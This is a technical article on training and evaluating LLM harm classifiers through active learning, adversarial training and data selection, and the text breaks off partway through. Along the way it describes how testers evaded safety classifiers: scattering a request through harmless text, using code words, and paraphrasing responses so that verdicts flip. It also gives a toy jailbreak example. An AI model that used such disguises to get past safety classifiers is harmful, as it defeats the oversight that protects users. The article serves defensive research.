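# Active learning and adversarial training for the robustness of harm classifiers

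## What harm classifiers do and why their training data must be chosen

A harm classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, decides whether text breaks a content policy. Companies that offer chatbots run these classifiers alongside the large language model that writes the answers, and use them to block a request, cut off an answer or pass a conversation to a human reviewer. Most are themselves language models, usually smaller than the one they protect, trained further on labelled examples of harmful and acceptable text. They do well on text that resembles those examples but often fail when someone rewords or disguises a harmful request.

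Developers try to fix this with two techniques that change which examples the classifier learns from. Active learning uses the current model to select the unlabelled items that people label next. Adversarial training adds texts that a person or another model wrote to cause errors. With either technique, developers can report success when they find more harmful items, when the classifier scores better on an ordinary test set, or when it resists attacks that were absent from its training. Only the last of these is robustness to new disguises, so it is easy to credit either technique with more than an experiment has shown.

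### Where the classifier sits

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a guard model as a function that takes a text, either a user's prompt or a model's response, and returns 0 or 1. A prompt classifier can stop a request before the language model writes anything, but its only input is the user's text. A response classifier checks the text that would reach the user. Some response classifiers run on the complete answer, while others, as *SalamahBench* (2026) describes, return a result as each token (a word or piece of a word) appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used one classifier on prompts and another on responses, and the response classifier could stop an answer mid-sentence.

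*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes ways that testers got around that pair. Some scattered a request in pieces through a longer harmless text, which the prompt classifier missed. Others drew out answers in code words, which look innocent to a classifier that never receives the prompt. The paper's replacement design scores the response together with its prompt. Human testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on the new design, against 13 in 695,000 on the old one. That is about half the rate, but the old rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 attempts, so the count alone is weak evidence. Search times also suggest that the new design is harder to break, since the one attack on it that worked across all the target questions took 100 hours to find, against an average of 27 hours for four such attacks on the old design.

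### From a score to a decision

A classifier normally computes a score, for example between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every text whose score reaches it. A system can have more than one threshold. *PGuard* (2026), a system from Alibaba that reads the protected model's internal activations, has separate thresholds for prompts and responses and for each category of harm.

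A classifier's true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable items it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging never reduces either rate. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) gives the extreme case of a detector that flags everything, which catches every intrusion but has a false positive rate of 100%. A true positive rate therefore means very little without the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by setting each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, before comparing how many attacks get through.

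### Why rare harm makes false alarms dominate

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts (0.1%) are harmful, a classifier with a true positive rate of 95% correctly flags 950 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable prompts. Under 9% of its 10,940 flags are therefore correct.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Write $\pi$ for the share of items that are harmful, $T$ for the true positive rate and $F$ for the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

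$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

How rare harm is in practice depends on the policy. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports hateful threats in 0.017% of prompts sampled from OpenAI's traffic and self-harm in 0.04%, while about 3.4% of a random sample fell into at least one of the paper's categories. The table applies the formula to the lowest and highest of these rates, and to two improvements to the classifier in the example.

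| Harmful share | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct alarms per million | False alarms per million | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 3.4% | 95% | 1% | 32,300 | 9,660 | 77.0% |
| 0.017% | 95% | 1% | 162 | 9,998 | 1.6% |

Cutting false positives tenfold would bring the classifier's precision close to 50%, whereas catching every harmful prompt would barely raise it. Axelsson reached the same conclusion about intrusion detection systems, and added that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all of them.

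A false positive rate of 1% is not a pessimistic assumption. In *PGuard*'s tests, two versions of the open classifier Qwen3Guard flagged 13.0% and 9.95% of WildChat prompts, but under 0.5% of the prompts in Alpaca, another test set. The tests used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe, and treated all the WildChat prompts as benign, so some of the flags may have been correct. Much lower rates are possible under a narrow policy. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system, which covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

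Ordinary test sets hide the problem because they contain far too much harm. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of a related kind of detector, which looks for AI agents hijacked by planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items. One detector they trained themselves ranked an attacked session above a clean one about 88% of the time, a respectable figure, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of sessions.

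Rarity also makes training harder. Someone who labels 2,000 random prompts from the example above can expect to find two harmful ones. For hateful threats at the rate in OpenAI's traffic, the expected number is one third. Random labelling yields mostly acceptable prompts, which is the first reason developers have to choose their training data.

### Jailbreak variants and surface features

The second reason is that people disguise harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input written to get harmful output from a language model despite its safeguards. A jailbreak variant rewords or disguises a harmful request but keeps its intent, and an attack family is a group of variants that share one kind of disguise.

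Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot whose only rule is never to give away the recipe for its house biscuit. A direct request would be "What is the recipe for the house biscuit?" A variant would be "I want to bake tonight exactly what is in your window. What should I put in my shopping bag, and how much of each?" The variant has the same intent but doesn't use the words "recipe" or "biscuit". Other requests framed as shopping questions would belong to the same attack family, and translations of the question into Welsh would form another. A classifier trained only on direct requests may have learned to flag any message with "recipe" next to "house biscuit". It will then miss the shopping question, and it may well flag a customer with an allergy who asks whether the recipe for the house biscuit contains nuts.

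Words like these are surface features, which occur alongside harm in the training data but don't themselves make a text harmful. Markov and colleagues found that their own model could label the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase were hateful. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "kill" a computer process. A classifier that relies on alarming words may flag that request.

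Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how much the wording of a response affects a guard model's verdict. One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, below the 0.5 needed to pass as safe. They then had a language model paraphrase a larger set of responses and tested the paraphrases on six guard models. Where a model had been confident that the original was safe, a paraphrase flipped the verdict in under 1% of cases. Where it had been confident that the original was unsafe, at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases. The second figure matters more because an attacker wants unsafe responses to pass as safe, but it should be discounted somewhat. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning,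 so some may have been milder than the originals. The percentages also appear to be based on small counts.

The usual measure of resistance to jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that get past the classifier or model being tested. This can differ from the share of attacks that the classifier fails to flag, because disguising a question can also make the model's answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in two disguises, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. In their tests with human attackers, a response counts as harmful only if it meets at least half as many points on a grading rubric as an unguarded model's response. A looser criterion would give a higher attack success rate for the same classifier.

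### Distribution shift and deliberate attack

A classifier can also receive unfamiliar text without anyone trying to fool it. This happens under distribution shift, when the texts it receives in use differ, as a population, from those in its training data. Markov and colleagues had public datasets of mostly short texts, often from Wikipedia and Twitter, while their production traffic consisted of much longer prompts. They scored their models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. For self-harm, a model trained on public data scored 0.063 on production traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086. Adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.621.

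Labeling text from the place where the classifier will be used is a fairly dependable remedy for ordinary shift. Deliberate attacks are harder to handle because attackers adapt their inputs to the classifier. Someone who finds a disguise that gets through can reuse it and share it, and the error rate on last month's traffic doesn't reflect this risk. If that disguise is patched, the attacker can look for another. Pinneri and Louizos argue that a guard model must cope with natural rewording before it can withstand targeted attacks. This is plausible, but their experiments don't include an attacker.

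### The active learning loop

The most common form of active learning is pool-based. The developer starts with some labelled items and a large pool of unlabelled ones, such as recent user prompts, and then repeats the following steps.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled items.
2. Score the items in the pool with it.
3. Select a small batch according to those scores.
4. Have people label the batch.
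5. Add the batch to the labelled items and go back to step 1.

Markov and colleagues ran three rounds of active learning, starting from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each round they scored 500,000 production samples and sent about 2,000 to annotators. They chose a mix of random samples, samples with a high score for some category of harm, and samples with a score near 0.5, where the model is least certain. About 40% of the selected samples belonged in a harmful category, compared with 3.4% under random selection. The retrained classifier also improved more on every category of a production validation set than it did with random selection.

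The gain in harmful items is large, but the experiment doesn't show that selecting uncertain items caused it, since selecting high-scoring items would find many harmful ones by itself. The experiment also didn't test jailbreak variants, and the developers said the model was still "not strong at handling typos and adversarial inputs". The selection rule gives reason to expect this weakness, because a disguised request that the classifier confidently scores at 0.01 is neither high-scoring nor borderline, and can reach an annotator only through the random samples.

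### The adversarial training objective

Adversarial training sets up a contest. One side rewrites labelled texts so as to make the classifier's error as large as possible, and the other side adjusts the classifier to make that worst-case error as small as possible. Deng and colleagues use a second language model as the rewriter, and call it the generator. Their objective is

$$\min_{p_\theta}\,\max_{p_\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

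Here $y$ is the correct label of an original text and $\tilde{x}$ is a rewrite of that text. The generator, with parameters $\phi$, produces rewrites with probabilities $p_\phi$. The classifier, with parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})$ to the correct label, so its loss, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})$, grows as that probability falls. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the generator's rewrites. The last term penalizes the generator as its output moves away from that of a fixed reference version, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the output has moved, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

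In practice, Deng and colleagues train the classifier and the generator in turn. The generator writes several rewrites of each labelled text, and the current classifier labels them. Deng and colleagues add the rewrites it mislabels to the training set and retrain the classifier from scratch. They also train the generator to prefer the rewrites that caused errors. They prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, such a contest converges to an equilibrium at which neither side can do better by changing alone. The proof assumes that both sides can adopt any probability distribution, which real networks cannot do, and a guarantee against this one generator would not cover a human attacker who rewrites text in other ways.

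Active learning and adversarial training both look for inputs that the current classifier handles badly, and both have to search again after each retraining because the weak spots change. Active learning selects from existing texts, which people then label. It suits a classifier that must handle the traffic it receives, but it cannot find a disguise that nobody has sent yet. Adversarial training creates new texts, so it can cover a disguise before the first user tries it. However, some of those texts will resemble nothing that a real attacker would write, and in a scheme like that of Deng and colleagues, each rewrite keeps the original's label even if the rewriting removed the harmful intent.

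## Selecting items on which models are uncertain or disagree

In each round of active learning, developers choose the few thousand texts that people have the capacity to label from a pool of perhaps several hundred thousand scored texts. They usually choose texts on which one model is uncertain or several models disagree. This can find far more harmful text than random selection, but it misses harmful text that every model confidently classifies as harmless, which may include the jailbreak variants that matter most.

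### Uncertainty in one model

Let $p$ be the probability of harm that a classifier assigns to a text, and $\tau$ its decision threshold. Uncertainty sampling selects the texts with the smallest value of

$$|p-\tau|.$$

Markov and colleagues credit the method to work that Lewis published in 1994 with Gale and with Catlett. If the classifier scores a text at 0.97, an annotator will usually agree, and the new label will change the classifier little. If the score is close to the threshold, the annotator could easily choose either label, so the classifier has more to learn from the answer.

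Predictive entropy expresses the same uncertainty in bits:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. When the threshold is 0.5, entropy and distance from the threshold rank texts in the same order. The rankings differ when the threshold is elsewhere, which can easily happen if a developer sets it to limit refusals, as Cunningham and colleagues did. With a threshold of 0.2, a text that scores 0.22 is very close to the threshold, but its entropy is only 0.76 bits. Entropy would rank it below a text that scores 0.5, even though the classifier flags that text by a wide margin.

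### Disagreement in a committee

A score can be uncertain because the text is borderline under the policy, or because the classifier has learned from too few texts like it. Query by committee is meant to distinguish these cases by comparing several models, which may differ in their random starting weights, their training data or the language model they started from. A substitute that takes less compute is to run one network several times with dropout, which switches off a random part of it on each run.

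In the simplest version each model votes. If $v$ of $M$ models flag the text, the vote entropy is

$$-\frac{v}{M}\log_2\frac{v}{M}-\Big(1-\frac{v}{M}\Big)\log_2\Big(1-\frac{v}{M}\Big),$$

where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. An even split gives 1 bit and a unanimous vote gives 0.

Votes throw away the scores behind them. Two models at 0.51 and two at 0.49 produce an even split and the highest possible vote entropy, although the four scores are nearly identical. The mutual-information score avoids this by working with the probabilities:

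$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

Here $p_m$ is the score from model $m$ and $\bar p$ is the mean score. The first term is the entropy of the committee's average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the members' own predictions. The difference, $I$, is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement, which is about 0.0003 bits for the four nearly identical scores. The name comes from information theory. If every member is equally likely to be the correct model, $I$ is how much information the item's label would give, on average, about which member is correct.

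The table shows these scores for three texts and four models, with a threshold of 0.5. Item C is a jailbreak that all four models miss.

| Item | Scores | Mean | Predictive entropy of the mean | Vote entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.62 bits |
| C | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

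Predictive entropy ranks A and B equally. Mutual information separates them because each model is quite confident about B. The four models' entropies for B are 0.29, 0.47, 0.29 and 0.47 bits, with a mean of 0.38, so B's mutual information is $1-0.38=0.62$ bits. A developer who can label only one text should generally choose B. Whatever the annotator decides, two of the models are badly wrong and retraining can correct them. A label for A may help much less, since the policy may be unclear about such a text and people might disagree about it too.

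Neither mutual information nor predictive entropy picks out item C. When every model gives the same score $p$, both terms of the formula equal $H(p)$, so the mutual information is zero whether the models are right or wrong. Item C's predictive entropy is 0.14 bits, the same as that of every harmless text that scores 0.02, and the pool contains many such texts.

If the fourth model scored item C at 0.90 instead of 0.02, C's mutual information would rise to 0.57 bits, almost as high as B's. A committee can therefore find an attack that most of its members miss, as long as one of them detects it.

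### OpenAI's moderation experiment

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, Markov and colleagues used three parallel streams to select the random, high-scoring and borderline texts. They included the random stream so that part of the training data would still resemble the traffic. The other two streams used the classifier's separate scores for eight categories of harm.

The developers then combined the streams and reweighted the texts according to their metadata, with weights proportional to the square root of the sample count. Under such a rule, a source with 10,000 texts counts ten times as much as a source with 100, instead of a hundred times, so small sources have more influence. The developers also changed the mix of streams over time to favor the categories that most needed improvement.

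The table gives the share of selected texts that annotators placed in each category, under this strategy and random selection. A text can belong to several categories.

| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
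| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Any category | 3.43% | 40.46% | 11.8 |

Active learning found 10 to 22 times as many harmful texts as random sampling, depending on the category. For hateful threats, a batch of 2,000 texts would contain about 13 examples instead of 0.6. Markov and colleagues report that this improved the classifier's performance up to tenfold for rare categories, though an increase that large is only possible where the starting score is very low.

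Markov and colleagues did not test the streams separately, so the contribution of the uncertain texts is unknown. If a classifier's scores are well calibrated, about half of the texts it scores at 0.5 are harmful. A 40% yield from the stream near 0.5 is therefore roughly what one should expect, and it doesn't show that the selection uncovered harm the classifier had missed.

At a rate of 3.4%, the 500,000 texts scored in each round contain about 17,000 harmful ones. A batch of 2,000 at a yield of 40% contains about 800 of them. Most of the other 16,000 may be ordinary cases that the classifier already handles well, but some may be like item C, and the experiment provides no way to count them.

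The experiment supports the claim that, for rare harms in real traffic, a mix of simple selection rules makes much better use of annotators' time than random selection. It did not test jailbreak variants.

### Keeping near-copies out of the batch

Uncertainty sampling scores each text separately, so a batch can fill up with near-copies. Suppose the bakery's pool contains 1,000 equally uncertain messages, of which 900 are versions of the shopping question, 60 are about allergies and 40 are in Welsh. A random batch of 30 from this pool would contain about 27 shopping questions. The last of these would probably add little to what the classifier had learned from the others.

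Diversity sampling spreads the batch over different kinds of text. A common method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar texts, and groups the embeddings into clusters. Taking texts from the bakery's three clusters in turn would give ten shopping questions, ten questions about allergies and ten messages in Welsh.

Markov and colleagues did not try this because of its computing cost. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, used it to build a family of guard models at Google. They started with about 134,000 texts. Language models had written 120,000 of these, and the rest came from a public Anthropic dataset. To choose which ones people would label, they used an algorithm called Cluster-Margin:

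1. Compute an embedding of every text with BERT, an older language model.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters.
3. Have Gemma 1, one of Google's open language models, estimate the probability $p$ that each text violates a policy, and take the texts with the smallest margin $|p-0.5|$. Also keep 10% of the high-margin examples, in case the model is confidently wrong about some of them.
4. Draw from the clusters in rotation until the batch is small enough.

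This left 15,000 texts. Three people rated each one, and the majority decided the label. The developers used 10,500 texts for training and 4,500 for testing.

The 10% allowance in step 3 is meant to catch texts like item C, but its effect is limited because the other high-margin texts drop out before the rotation begins. If the developers had instead drawn from clusters of the whole pool, they would have labelled some texts from any attack family with an unusual form, such as Welsh translations, however low their scores were. Clustering would still work only for disguises that look different from ordinary text. A request for the biscuit recipe written as a shopping question would probably end up in the same cluster as real shopping questions.

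Zeng and colleagues did not train a comparison model on 15,000 texts chosen at random, so the effect of the selection is unknown. Their closest comparison is with the first Llama Guard, a Meta model of similar size trained on a similar amount of data. Averaged over two public test sets, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.845 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma and 0.737 for Llama Guard. But the two also differed in their base models, training texts and policies.

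Another weakness of their own test set is that it went through the same selection as the training data. It therefore contains an unusually large share of texts about which Gemma 1 was uncertain, and relatively few that Gemma 1 confidently misjudged. On the prompts in this set, ShieldGemma had an F1 score of 82.8 and WildGuard, a competing guard model, had 77.9. (F1 combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100.) The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) later gave scores for both models on WildGuard's test set, which includes adversarial prompts. ShieldGemma scored 54.2 and WildGuard 88.9. That test favors WildGuard, whose training data came from the same collection, so neither ranking is neutral. To find out whether selection has improved robustness, a developer needs a test set that was not filtered by uncertainty.

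### Disagreement on items that already have labels

Some later guard models use disagreement to get more out of data that already has labels. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. After a first stage of training on about 127,000 examples, they sampled several answers from the model for each example and called the example hard if at least one answer was right and at least one was wrong.

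They then trained the model further on the hard examples with direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected answer less likely. They used correct answers as the preferred ones and incorrect answers as the rejected ones. They gave more weight to examples with more wrong answers, with weights ranging from 0.8 to 1.2. In another version, they added hard examples found by three more models, each trained on a different part of the data.

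The procedure resembles query by committee, but it uses repeated answers from one model instead of answers from several models. Like query by committee, it misses consistent errors. It drops any example that the model always gets wrong, because there is no correct answer to prefer. If the model gave the right verdict on item C 2% of the time, a set of eight sampled answers would include a correct one only about 15% of the time.

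The measured gains are small. For the largest model, F1 averaged over three tasks (judging prompts, judging responses and recognising refusals) rose from 83.34 after the first stage to 83.59 with the model's own hard examples, and to 84.04 with those from the other models. The two smaller models gained 0.7 and 1.0 points overall. However, the smallest model's F1 on judging prompts, the task closest to catching jailbreaks, fell from 78.57 to 77.18.

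It's also unclear what caused the gains, since the second stage changed both the training method and the choice of examples. The natural control would be to use the same training method on an equal number of randomly chosen examples. That would take some work, because somebody would have to write a wrong answer to reject for each example the model always gets right. Liu, Gao and colleagues did not report such a control.

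They argued that their model is more robust to adversarial attacks, citing its 5.36-point lead over the runner-up on ToxicChat, which includes some adversarial prompts. On WildGuard's test set, which also contains adversarial prompts, their model led WildGuard by only 0.27 points. These results compare complete systems on ordinary benchmarks, and they don't show how the model handles an attack family absent from its training.

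The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a different use of disagreement, in which conflicting models produce a new label. The Qwen Team had about 1.19 million training examples and wanted a "controversial" class for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Few examples had that label, so the team created it in three steps:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half, train a strict model that tends to answer "unsafe" and a loose model that tends to answer "safe", by changing the proportion of safe and unsafe examples.
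3. Apply each pair of models to the half that they did not learn from, and mark an example as controversial when their answers conflict.

(The report contradicts itself about step 2. It first states that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, and then that the strict models had extra safe examples.)

In effect, the team built a committee of two models that would disagree in a controlled way. Their disagreements identify text near the boundary, where a slightly more lenient policy would change the verdict. If both models label a jailbreak safe, the method does not mark it as controversial.

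To test the new "controversial" label, the team trained its 4-billion-parameter model with and without it. Users can run the version trained with it in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. The table gives F1 on three of the seven prompt benchmarks and the average over all seven.

| Version | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation set | Aegis | Average of seven |
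|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the class | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| With the class, strict mode | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| With the class, loose mode | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 85.1 |
| With the class, better mode for each benchmark | 80.9 | 80.2 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

The team emphasises an average improvement of 3.6 points, which comes from using the better mode for each benchmark. A user who kept to one mode would do slightly worse on average than with the model that lacks the class, although on responses strict mode does better, averaging 83.1 against 82.2. The label is still useful to a company that knows how strict its policy is. But moving the threshold of an ordinary classifier also makes it stricter or looser, and the team did not compare the two. The experiment tests a labelling scheme, so it provides no evidence about which items to select.

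### Attempts to isolate the effect of selection

A clean test would change only the rule for choosing examples and keep the base model, the number of examples and the labelling the same. Recent guard-model reports tend to vary other things. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guard model for AI agents, compares combinations of data sources but not selection rules. The combined data did best on the benchmarks built for the project, but the differences were within one or two points.

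*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, compares two guard models that both started from Qwen3-8B. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, trained on 2.80 million examples, had higher F1 scores than Qwen3Guard-8B, trained on 1.19 million. The larger training set may well explain the difference. Any test of selection rules should therefore hold the amount of data constant, since otherwise a rule could look better just because it selects more examples.

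Some evidence from another field suggests that choosing the most uncertain items can produce a worse training set. *Learn More with Less* (2026), which studies how to select mathematics problems for training language models, compared the 30% of problems with the highest uncertainty with an equal number chosen by a measure of whether different signs of uncertainty agree. The paper concludes that selecting by highest uncertainty alone skews the difficulty of the training set and can hurt generalisation. Harm classification might behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the hardest items make the best training set.

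The closest thing to a clean test for harm classification uses images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, had a language model propose borderline cases under a written policy and an image generator produce them. The classifier under study and three rater models then judged every image. An image entered the "hard" pool if the raters agreed with each other but not with the classifier, or if the raters split. When the raters split, they reconsidered after a round of debate, and three stronger models settled any remaining split. A "regular" pool contained images chosen without regard to disagreement.

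The researchers retrieved the four images most similar to each test image from one of the pools and added them, with their labels, to the classifier's prompt, without retraining the classifier. With only the written policy, the classifier missed 41.3% of the 872 unsafe test images. It missed 29.7% with four regular examples and 24.5% with four hard examples, although the hard pool had only 50 images and the regular pool had 350.

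The difference between the two pools is about 45 images. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the difference could still be statistically significant, because both conditions used the same test images and an image-by-image comparison would be more sensitive. In a small control on 98 unsafe images, the classifier also did better with hard examples. It missed 27.6% of the images with similar hard examples, and 38.8% with either similar regular examples or random examples from both pools.

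The study's other results are less encouraging. When the researchers built the hard pool with an older set of models, they could not distinguish its effect from that of the policy alone. On a private benchmark of real advertisements, hard examples lowered the miss rate by 2.8 percentage points relative to the policy alone, while regular examples raised it by 1.4. The main test set included only 46 safe images, too few to measure false alarms reliably.

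The study gives modest support to the claim that examples chosen because models disagree on them are more useful than ordinary ones. It remains unclear whether the same holds for training a text classifier, and the study did not include attackers who adapt their disguises.

### Errors that all the models share

A committee of models can find more missed items when its members' errors overlap less. Suppose each of four models misses 30% of the jailbreak variants in a pool. If their misses were independent, all four would miss the same variant only 0.8% of the time ($0.3^4$), and the models would disagree on nearly all the variants that any one of them misses. If all four always missed the same variants, they would never disagree, so disagreement would not help identify the 30% they miss.

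In practice, the overlap is probably considerable. Guard models often share a base model, as the two in *TRACE*'s comparison do, and they may also share training data. Liu, Gao and colleagues trained their three extra models on different subsets, but every subset included the WildGuard data, which makes up 68% of the full collection. The three initial raters in the image study were separate calls to models of the same family. A committee also can't make up for something missing from all its members' data. Only about 5% of the training samples that Markov and colleagues used were in languages other than English. Four classifiers trained on those samples with different random seeds would probably all do badly on the bakery's Welsh variants.

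Shared errors do more damage when models also supply the labels. For its unlabelled data, the Qwen Team had several Qwen models vote on whether each text was safe. The resulting labels had an F1 score above 0.9 against human labels on a validation set. But if all the voting models mistake a disguised harmful request for a safe one, it enters the training data labelled safe, and the new classifier learns to let it through.

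One remedy is to compare the classifier with models that have different weaknesses. The first selection rule in the image study does this by selecting items on which a panel unanimously contradicts the classifier. If the classifier scored item C at 0.02 and every member of an unrelated panel flagged it, the item would go into the hard pool despite the classifier's confidence. But the panel's verdict also becomes the item's label, so if every member is wrong, the pool gains a false label.

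A developer can also train a separate model to predict when the classifier is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) evaluates such models, which estimate the probability that a guard model's decision is correct. The developer can then accept the decisions with the highest estimates and send the rest for review. With Qwen3Guard as the classifier, about 36% of decisions could skip review if the developer tolerates errors in 10% of them. These figures come from test sets and would not carry over to ordinary traffic. If only 0.1% of prompts are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is wrong 0.1% of the time, so an error rate of 10% would be far worse than flagging nothing. The separate model could in principle catch the classifier's confident mistakes, but probably only those that resemble mistakes it has learned to recognise.

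Random selection doesn't depend on any model's predictions, so OpenAI's random stream remains valuable even though it finds so little harm. However, finding rare failures this way takes many labels. If one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak that every model confidently misses, a developer must label 10,000 random prompts to find one example on average. A system that labels 2,000 prompts per round and chooses a third of them at random would find one about every fifteen rounds.

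## Selecting items on which annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree about a text because one of them made a careless mistake, which a new label will fix, or because they hold different opinions, which more labels won't resolve. Two forms of active learning take this into account when deciding which texts need more labels and who should supply them. They can reduce the number of labels needed for contested questions such as hate speech, but the experiments on them don't measure robustness to jailbreak variants.

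### Four causes and four responses

Suppose five people label messages to the bakery's chatbot under its rule about the biscuit recipe. The table shows four messages on which they might disagree.

| Cause | Message | Why the labels differ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | "What time do you open on Sunday?" | One annotator clicked the wrong button | Relabel the message |
| Unclear policy | "Does the house biscuit contain butter?" | The rule doesn't say whether one ingredient counts as part of the recipe | Rewrite the rule and relabel the messages it affects |
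| Missing context | "And how much of that?" | The meaning depends on earlier messages | Show annotators the conversation |
| Difference in judgement | "I've moved abroad and miss your biscuits. How could I bake something close?" | Some annotators see an attempt to get the recipe, others a request for baking tips | Keep a soft label |

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If three of five call a message harmful, its soft label is 0.6, whereas a majority label would be 1. Soft labels suit only the last row. In the first row, a soft label would record the question about opening hours as 20% harmful because of one wrong click. Adding context helps only if the classifier receives the same context. Otherwise, the classifier has to predict labels that depend on text missing from its input.

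Published lists of the causes of annotator disagreement differ. *Why Don’t You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sloppy annotation, ambiguous text, missing information and subjectivity, but has no category for an unclear policy. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with online toxicity, lists unclear task descriptions as a separate cause. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a reclaimed slur as an example of missing context, because it may be hate speech depending on who wrote it.

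To find out how common each cause of disagreement is, Sandri and colleagues had a linguist examine 2,574 tweets on which five crowdworkers had split four to one or three to two about whether the tweet was offensive. The linguist attributed 66% of the splits mainly to subjectivity, 20% to ambiguity, 14% to missing information and 0.5% to sloppy annotation. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause.

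The figure for sloppy annotation is probably too low for ordinary labelling projects. The tweets came from a dataset with strict quality control, and an outsider can recognise a mistake only when the label is plainly absurd. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) asked annotators to review their own disagreements about 47 Reddit comments. They attributed the disagreement to error on 2% to 21% of the comments, depending on the question. They may have admitted mistakes too readily, since they could see their colleagues' answers.

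Many of the other disagreements in that review were between answers that could both be correct. Annotators had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. However, these questions were about what a toxic comment implied, and the sample included only comments that the annotators already agreed were toxic. The review therefore has little bearing on disagreements about whether a text is harmful.

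A developer can separate some of the causes of disagreement by giving annotators the same text twice. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends comparing how consistently annotators agree with each other with how consistently each one repeats their own answers. Annotators who contradict their earlier answers are probably careless or unsure. If annotators repeat their answers but disagree with each other, they may hold different views or read the policy differently.

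### OpenAI's check for mislabelled items

Markov and colleagues tried to clarify the rules and reduce plain errors. They held regular calibration sessions to discuss borderline texts and cases where outside annotators disagreed with OpenAI's auditors. They then rewrote the labelling instructions with clearer definitions and more examples.

They also changed how they measured annotators' work, because harm is rare and an annotator who marked everything acceptable would score well on simple accuracy. For each category, the auditors reviewed ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model had scored above 0.5, and calculated an F1 score from these.

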